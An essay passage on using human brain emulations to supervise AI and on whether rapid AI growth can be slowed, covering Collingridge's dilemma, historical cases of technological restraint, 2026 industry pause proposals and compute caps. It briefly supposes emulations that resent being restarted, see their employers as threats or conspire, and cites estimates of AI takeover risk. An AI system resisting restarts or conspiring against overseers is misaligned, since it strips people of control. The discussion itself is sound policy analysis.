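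Loyalty is a separate problem, because even a perfect copy of a trustworthy person might not stay trustworthy in such a strange position. It would have enormous power over people who seemed almost motionless to it, and might reasonably want rights that they were unwilling to grant. Restarting it from a saved state would limit drift, but an emulation that disliked being restarted might come to see its employers as a threat. Shulman recommends choosing, testing and cultivating the first emulations very carefully, since later ones might be copied from them. Supervisors copied from several different people would find it harder to conspire than identical copies would, but they would also trust one another less.

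Timing is now a bigger problem for the plan than any of these. Emulating a human brain still looks decades away, whereas AI systems already do much of the work of building their successors. If AI sped up the neuroscience enough to close the gap, it would be helping to build its own supervisors, and people would have to check that it had copied the brains accurately. Emulations might still take over some of the supervision later, but people would need other ways to keep control until then.

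## Can fast growth be slowed or stopped on purpose?

Governments, companies and scientists have sometimes delayed, confined or given up a technology, although von Neumann and Vinge both thought it hopeless to try to stop a useful one. In 2026 the heads of leading AI companies began to say that their industry should slow down. Whether an attempt to slow or stop a technology succeeds depends partly on how early people make it.

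### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. Once the harm is clear, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge called this dependence entrenchment.

Leaded petrol was phased out on purpose, but it took decades. American companies began selling it in 1923. After several workers at the plants that made the additive died of lead poisoning, the manufacturer suspended sales in 1925. A government committee then found no proof that car exhaust harmed the public, and sales resumed. Engineers spent the next fifty years designing engines and refineries around the additive. The evidence of harm became strong in the 1970s, but the United States did not finish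 removing lead from petrol for road vehicles until 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021.

Faster growth leaves less time between noticing a harm and being stuck with it. Suppose people first notice the harm a machine does when 1,000 exist, and can no longer do without it when a million exist. They have about 20 years to act if the number doubles every two years, but only about ten months if it doubles every month.

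If an emulation economy doubled every month, equipment from a year earlier would make up only one part in 4,096 of the total, so scrapping it would cost little. Withdrawing the emulations themselves would be much harder, because they would have interests, friends and perhaps property or votes.

Collingridge advised choosing technologies whose mistakes people can find early and correct cheaply, because he didn't think better forecasting would solve the problem. For emulations, this would mean making few copies until people had watched the first ones for several years. The owner of the first emulation would lose a lot of money by waiting, because its value would come from cheap copies.

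### Which technologies come first

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom is more pessimistic about bans. His technological completion conjecture holds that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological work effectively stops. The conjecture is hard to test because a technology that nobody builds for a thousand years could still appear later.

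But even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't determine when each capability arrives or which comes first. Bostrom recommends trying to change the order by speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, which he calls differential technological development. If a dangerous tool would arrive in year 10 and the defence against it in year 12, bringing the defence forward by three years would remove the period of exposure, even if the dangerous tool isn't delayed.

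People often can't tell which technologies are protective. Software that finds security flaws helps both attackers and defenders. Brain scanning could lead to emulations or, as Bostrom fears, to brain-inspired AI.

Slowing everything down also carries risk. Bostrom distinguishes risks that build up for as long as a situation lasts, such as nuclear war, from the risk of making a particular transition, which depends on how well people have prepared. If a disaster unrelated to AI has a 0.5 per cent chance of happening each year, a ten-year delay exposes people to a risk of about 5 per cent. The delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the danger of the transition by more than 5 percentage points. By that reasoning, a delay that nobody uses to prepare does more harm than good.

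### When restraint has worked

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, in case one produced a dangerous microbe. Researchers seem to have complied. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the estimated risk. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these precautions into rules for the research it funded, then relaxed them within a few years as the danger began to seem smaller. By 1982 patients could buy insulin made by modified bacteria. The scientists delayed most of the field by only seven months and steered it towards safer methods, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory.

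The scientists' rules did not prevent weapons work. The Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly ran a huge programme to make them. Western governments did not fully understand the programme until a senior scientist defected in 1989.

Scientists have cloned human embryos, but there is no confirmed case of a cloned person. Scottish researchers announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in February 1997, and 19 European countries signed a ban on cloning people within a year. The United Nations could agree only on a non-binding declaration, and the United States has no federal ban. The bans that exist have been easy to keep because few people want cloning. The technique was unreliable (Dolly was the only success from 277 attempts), and infertile couples had better options. Editing the genes of babies, which more parents might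 want, was also widely condemned, but in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had done it in secret. A court later jailed him for three years.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up nuclear tests in the atmosphere in 1963. France stopped in 1974 and China in 1980. They could all keep testing underground, and anyone who cheated would have spread radioactive dust that other countries could detect. Bombs have been harder to restrain, but fewer countries have them than President Kennedy feared. He warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. Nine have them today, partly because bomb fuel takes large, expensive plants to make, which inspectors and satellites can look for.

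Countries that joined the Montreal Protocol have cut their production of the ozone-depleting gases it covers by about 99 per cent. Chemical companies had substitutes to sell, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Independent scientists can also check compliance by sampling the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas had been rising since about 2012. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again soon after the authorities there responded.

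| Technology | Producers | Can outsiders see violations? | Substitute | Military value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing (from 1974) | Few laboratories, many on public grants | Partly | Safer ways of doing the same research | Low for most experiments | Short pause, then rules |
| Human cloning (from 1997) | Few skilled laboratories | Partly | Other fertility treatment | Almost none | No confirmed case |
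| Atmospheric nuclear tests (from 1963) | A few governments | Yes | Underground tests | High | Ended in 1980 |
| Nuclear weapons (from 1970) | Countries with special plants | Partly | Protection by an ally | Very high | Spread slowed |
| Ozone-depleting gases (from 1987) | Few companies | Yes | Other gases | Low | Nearly eliminated |

Restraint was most complete where there were few producers, violations were easy to see, substitutes were available and armies had little use for the technology. Governments accepted a limit on something with high military value only when they could see violations and had another way to get most of the benefit. But five cases can't prove much, and none of these technologies grew anywhere near as fast as Hanson's emulation economy.

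### How AI and emulation compare

AI has few producers. In *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, says the agreement of fewer than ten people would probably be enough for a slowdown. They include the heads of AI companies, the leaders of a couple of countries and perhaps some people in China. But he adds that none of the company heads wants to hear the case for acting alone.

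Violations are only partly visible. Outsiders can see a large data centre, but not whether its owners are using it to serve customers or to train a stronger model, and they can't see a better algorithm at all. For most users, existing models are a reasonable substitute for more powerful ones. 80,000 Hours points out that if companies stopped building more powerful AI tomorrow, people could keep using the AI they already have. But existing models won't satisfy a company or an army that fears a rival will build something better. AI's military value is also very high, so on these criteria it resembles nuclear weapons more than ozone-depleting gases.

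Emulation would be easier to restrain at first, because scanning a human brain would take enormous facilities and fewer than 500 people work in the field. But once somebody had an accurate emulation, it could be copied, and its 10,000 terabytes would fit on about 330 large hard drives. People who wanted to restrict emulation would therefore face an extreme form of Collingridge's dilemma, because they would have to act before the first emulation existed, when they would know least about its effects.

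### The attempts of 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that automated AI research might advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to back international work on ways of controlling how fast the whole industry automates its research, but did not ask anyone to slow down. One signatory, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, later wrote that no company could "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Sloan, *Pacing consensus*, 2026).

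OpenAI then paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI used the time to tighten security and run more tests, but released Astra even though outside testers couldn't tell whether it was safe. Nobody could have forced the company to pause or to extend the pause. Since 2025, its safety policy has allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

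In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slower pace of AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators this access. Amodei says some ways of coordinating on speed are legally difficult and would need government support.

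He gives a reason for slowing down now that he thinks did not apply in 2023, when others first proposed a pause. The models of that time were too weak to show how a dangerous AI might behave, so researchers would have had little to study. Present models misbehave in ways worth studying, and he thinks an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. This is one answer to Collingridge, since a slowdown now would come when people can already see the problems but the most powerful systems don't yet exist. It depends on those problems resembling the ones in later systems.

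Later that month the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks, as Axios reported. On 29 September President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which sets out four layers of checks: controls on the models, an internal team to test the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the document is not legally binding, carries no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge, though Trump called it "morally binding". None of the four layers limits how fast anyone may improve AI.

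According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed on 3 December to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. These deadlines make it easier to notice a company that does nothing. But the companies choose their own auditors, and the signatories did not agree on what an auditor must test.

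Amodei (2026) went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined a US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace for the most powerful models. Regulators could block a model that crossed a threshold of ability without matching safeguards. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he named no thresholds and wants a qualified agency to set them.

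Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company will move more than 100 additional employees to safety and related work, and that smaller-scale research is continuing, which will make up for some of the delay. If Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, as METR estimates, they now make as much progress in six weeks as they used to make in three months.

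OpenAI's leaders replied within hours, calling for a flexible cap on how much smarter than humans an AI may be, which companies could raise as safety methods improved. They proposed measuring ability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Pachocki acknowledged that companies calculate perplexity differently. The score would also miss abilities that a model gains in later stages of training, which may be the dangerous ones. OpenAI did not explain what governments should do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

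| 2026 | Step | What it committed anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| July | *Pacing the Frontier* statement | Nothing |
| August | OpenAI's training pause | Nothing beyond the company's own decision |
| September | Amodei's first essay | Anthropic admits outside evaluators |
| September | US–China agreement | Report incidents and keep talking |
| September | White House accord | Six companies set up controls and audits, with no penalty for failing to |
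| November | Amodei's second essay | Anthropic delays one training run and makes new models wait 14 days before working on their successors |
| November | OpenAI's proposed cap | Nothing yet |

Meanwhile, other companies kept going. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four new Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic's measures are all voluntary, and Diario TI reports that Amodei describes them as experiments, not permanent commitments. They did put the company at some competitive disadvantage, since rival American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

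Critics suspect that Anthropic, which had just raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, wants regulation to hold back smaller competitors. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to the largest developers, which weakens this suspicion but doesn't remove it, because a small company that grew large enough would come under rules Anthropic had helped to write.

### What a waiting period would do

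Under an Anthropic rule, a new model that advances the frontier can't do research on later models, apart from safety work, for 14 days after its training ends. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor and wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first. In Ord's terms, this would set a minimum generation time.

The table assumes that only the waiting period takes time, that each model requires the one before it, and that each one doubles the level of AI.

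| Waiting period | Six generations take at least | Most growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 12 weeks | 67 million-fold |
| 60 days | 1 year | 64-fold |
| 90 days | 1½ years | 16-fold |

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, harshly criticizes the 14 days. He had earlier compared Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour when he should stop. He now thinks 85 would be a fairer figure than 50 for the speed Amodei proposes.

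The table supports him on the 14-day wait but less so on longer ones. Training a model now takes around three months, so a 14-day wait would lengthen each generation by at most 16 per cent, while a 90-day wait could double its length. If the loop became very fast, a 90-day wait would slow it greatly. But developers could keep using their older models during the wait, and could make many small improvements that they didn't count as advancing the frontier. Enforcing the rule would require outsiders who could check for both.

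### Slow down now, later or not at all

Paul Christiano, an OpenAI Foundation board member and former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, argued for slowing down immediately in three public lectures in Toronto in November. He thinks that building AI as quickly and easily as possible would carry roughly a 50% risk that AI systems take over from people. He says any such figure is a subjective opinion, because no model or set of comparable cases can supply one. He also sees no sign that progress will slow by itself within four years, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

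In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Christiano says that slowing down in the middle of a rapid acceleration would be costly and painful. Companies don't protect their models and research secrets well enough, so if one of them built a very powerful AI and held it back, someone could steal it and carry on. He therefore wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can keep their models and secrets secure.

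80,000 Hours gives another reason why slowing down gets harder over time. If OpenAI paused for a month today, its competitors would get about a month ahead. If a competitor's AI did all of its research, the competitor might make several months' progress in that time. Together these are good reasons to improve security and agree on rules early, but weaker reasons for one company to pause alone, because its rivals could use the time to get ahead.

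The economist Noah Smith, on his blog Noahpinion, doubts that slowing down would achieve much. He argues that if AI can start an intelligence explosion once it reaches a certain level of ability, developers will get it there sooner or later. Halving the pace would only delay the explosion from, say, 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and he agrees with Vinge that a halt is impossible. He also thinks that human safety research would fall behind as soon as an explosion began, and that even steady progress at the present rate might be nearly as dangerous.

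Smith is probably right that a slowdown can't prevent something inevitable, but he treats a few years' delay as nearly worthless. Amodei's whole plan is to gain a year or two, and Smith's own figures put the delay at two to five. Smith also considers only slowing the approach to the threshold, while rules such as a waiting period would slow growth after it. Twenty doublings with a 90-day wait before each would take about five years. That is enough time to pass further laws, but the waiting period would have to be in force before the doublings began.

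People who want fast progress could also have reasons to slow down. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) makes this argument in its subtitle, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". This adapts a saying from American military training, meaning that hurrying causes mistakes that lose more time than the hurrying saves. The history of gene therapy offers some support. In 1999 an 18-year-old volunteer, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a trial whose researchers had broken safety rules. The field lost money and public trust, and US regulators didn't approve a gene therapy for an inherited disease until 2017. Genetic engineering after Asilomar, by contrast, grew into a large industry within a decade or so, but the two fields also differed in how hard the science was. The argument works only for accidents that people can recover from, and it gives a reckless company little reason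 to slow down if the whole industry would share the blame.

The Trump administration opposes any slowdown. Trump signed the accord on controls, but the Associated Press reported the same week that he had vowed never to "stifle" AI. Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, long the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September that a 10 per cent risk of human extinction, a figure associated with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, was "not grounded on science". Christiano would agree that no scientific model produces such figures. But nobody has a scientific model showing that the risk is small either. A slowdown would also make the chips Nvidia sells less valuable.

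Freedom Bunker quotes a different objection from Brivael Le Pogam, who runs an AI video company. He complains that Amodei says plenty about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down. Bostrom has the same worry about a singleton. Dividing the power to halt a model among an agency, the courts and outside evaluators would help, but each would take time to act.

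### Would China overtake?

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* finds that an American slowdown is less likely to give China the lead than many people think. That risk is the most common objection to a slowdown. The article estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow closely by learning from American models' outputs, published research and methods that have already worked. If American companies held back each new model for another six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it.

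That effect is weaker if the Americans slow the research itself, since Chinese developers could then narrow the gap, but they couldn't overtake the leader by copying it. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably regulate without first reaching an agreement with China. The size of the gap is a rough estimate, and the gap would shrink if models were stolen.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a study by the RAND think tank of American strategy. According to RAND, it is unknown whether countries can cooperate on restraint, or whether one country could suppress another's AI programme by controlling technology. RAND recommends that the government spend money now to keep its options open, including on ways to monitor computing and verify agreements, much as Collingridge would have advised. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, compares present policy to improving a car's engine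 and spending nothing on the brakes.

### What a slowdown can act on

Governments can limit only what they can find and count, and AI chips are harder to copy or hide than knowledge. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest features on chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the leading AI chips. Regulators can therefore control chips to limit AI, somewhat as they control bomb fuel to limit nuclear weapons. The chip bottleneck also slows growth without regulation.

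One proposal is to cap the computing that a company may use to train a single model and to raise the cap slowly. However, 80,000 Hours explains that better algorithms achieve more with the same computing. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient each year and, without a cap, training would use 3.3 times as much computing each year, in line with the growth in chips. Together, these would give about a tenfold gain a year. With a fixed cap, the gain would still be threefold, so the cap would roughly halve the number of doublings each year. To hold AI at the same level, regulators would have to cut the cap to a third of its previous level every year.

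Another way to slow growth is to limit how much of a company's computing goes to research. Rodriguez and Cox report that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, suggests companies should use 80 per cent of their computing to serve customers and 20 per cent for research. If a company now used 60 per cent for research, this would cut its research computing to a third. But with the number of chips growing 3.3-fold a year, its research computing would return to its old level in 11 months and then grow as fast as before. A limit on the number of chips, by contrast, can lower the rate of growth.

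A cap on computing power would slow AI researchers because both they and their experiments run on chips. Companies could choose how to divide a fixed supply of chips between researchers and experiments, but they couldn't get around the cap by adding researchers. If computing power and researchers are hard to substitute for each other, as one of Whitfill and Wu's models suggests, even a cap on experiments alone would slow progress a good deal.

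A slowdown that restricted only software research could cause problems later, because factories would keep making chips. The stock of chips would grow by about 15 per cent during a six-week pause and roughly 400-fold over five years. After five years, a company that resumed research could run 400 times as many copies of any new AI. The same would happen if people delayed emulation but not computing, since the first emulation could be copied onto all the accumulated hardware. A long delay would therefore have to cover chips as well.

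Hardware limits would also become less useful as emulations became more efficient. One emulation at the electrical level of detail would need a gigawatt on today's chips, which nobody could hide. An emulation at the level of individual neurons would need 100 kilowatts, about what 80 American homes use on average, and could run in an ordinary office building.
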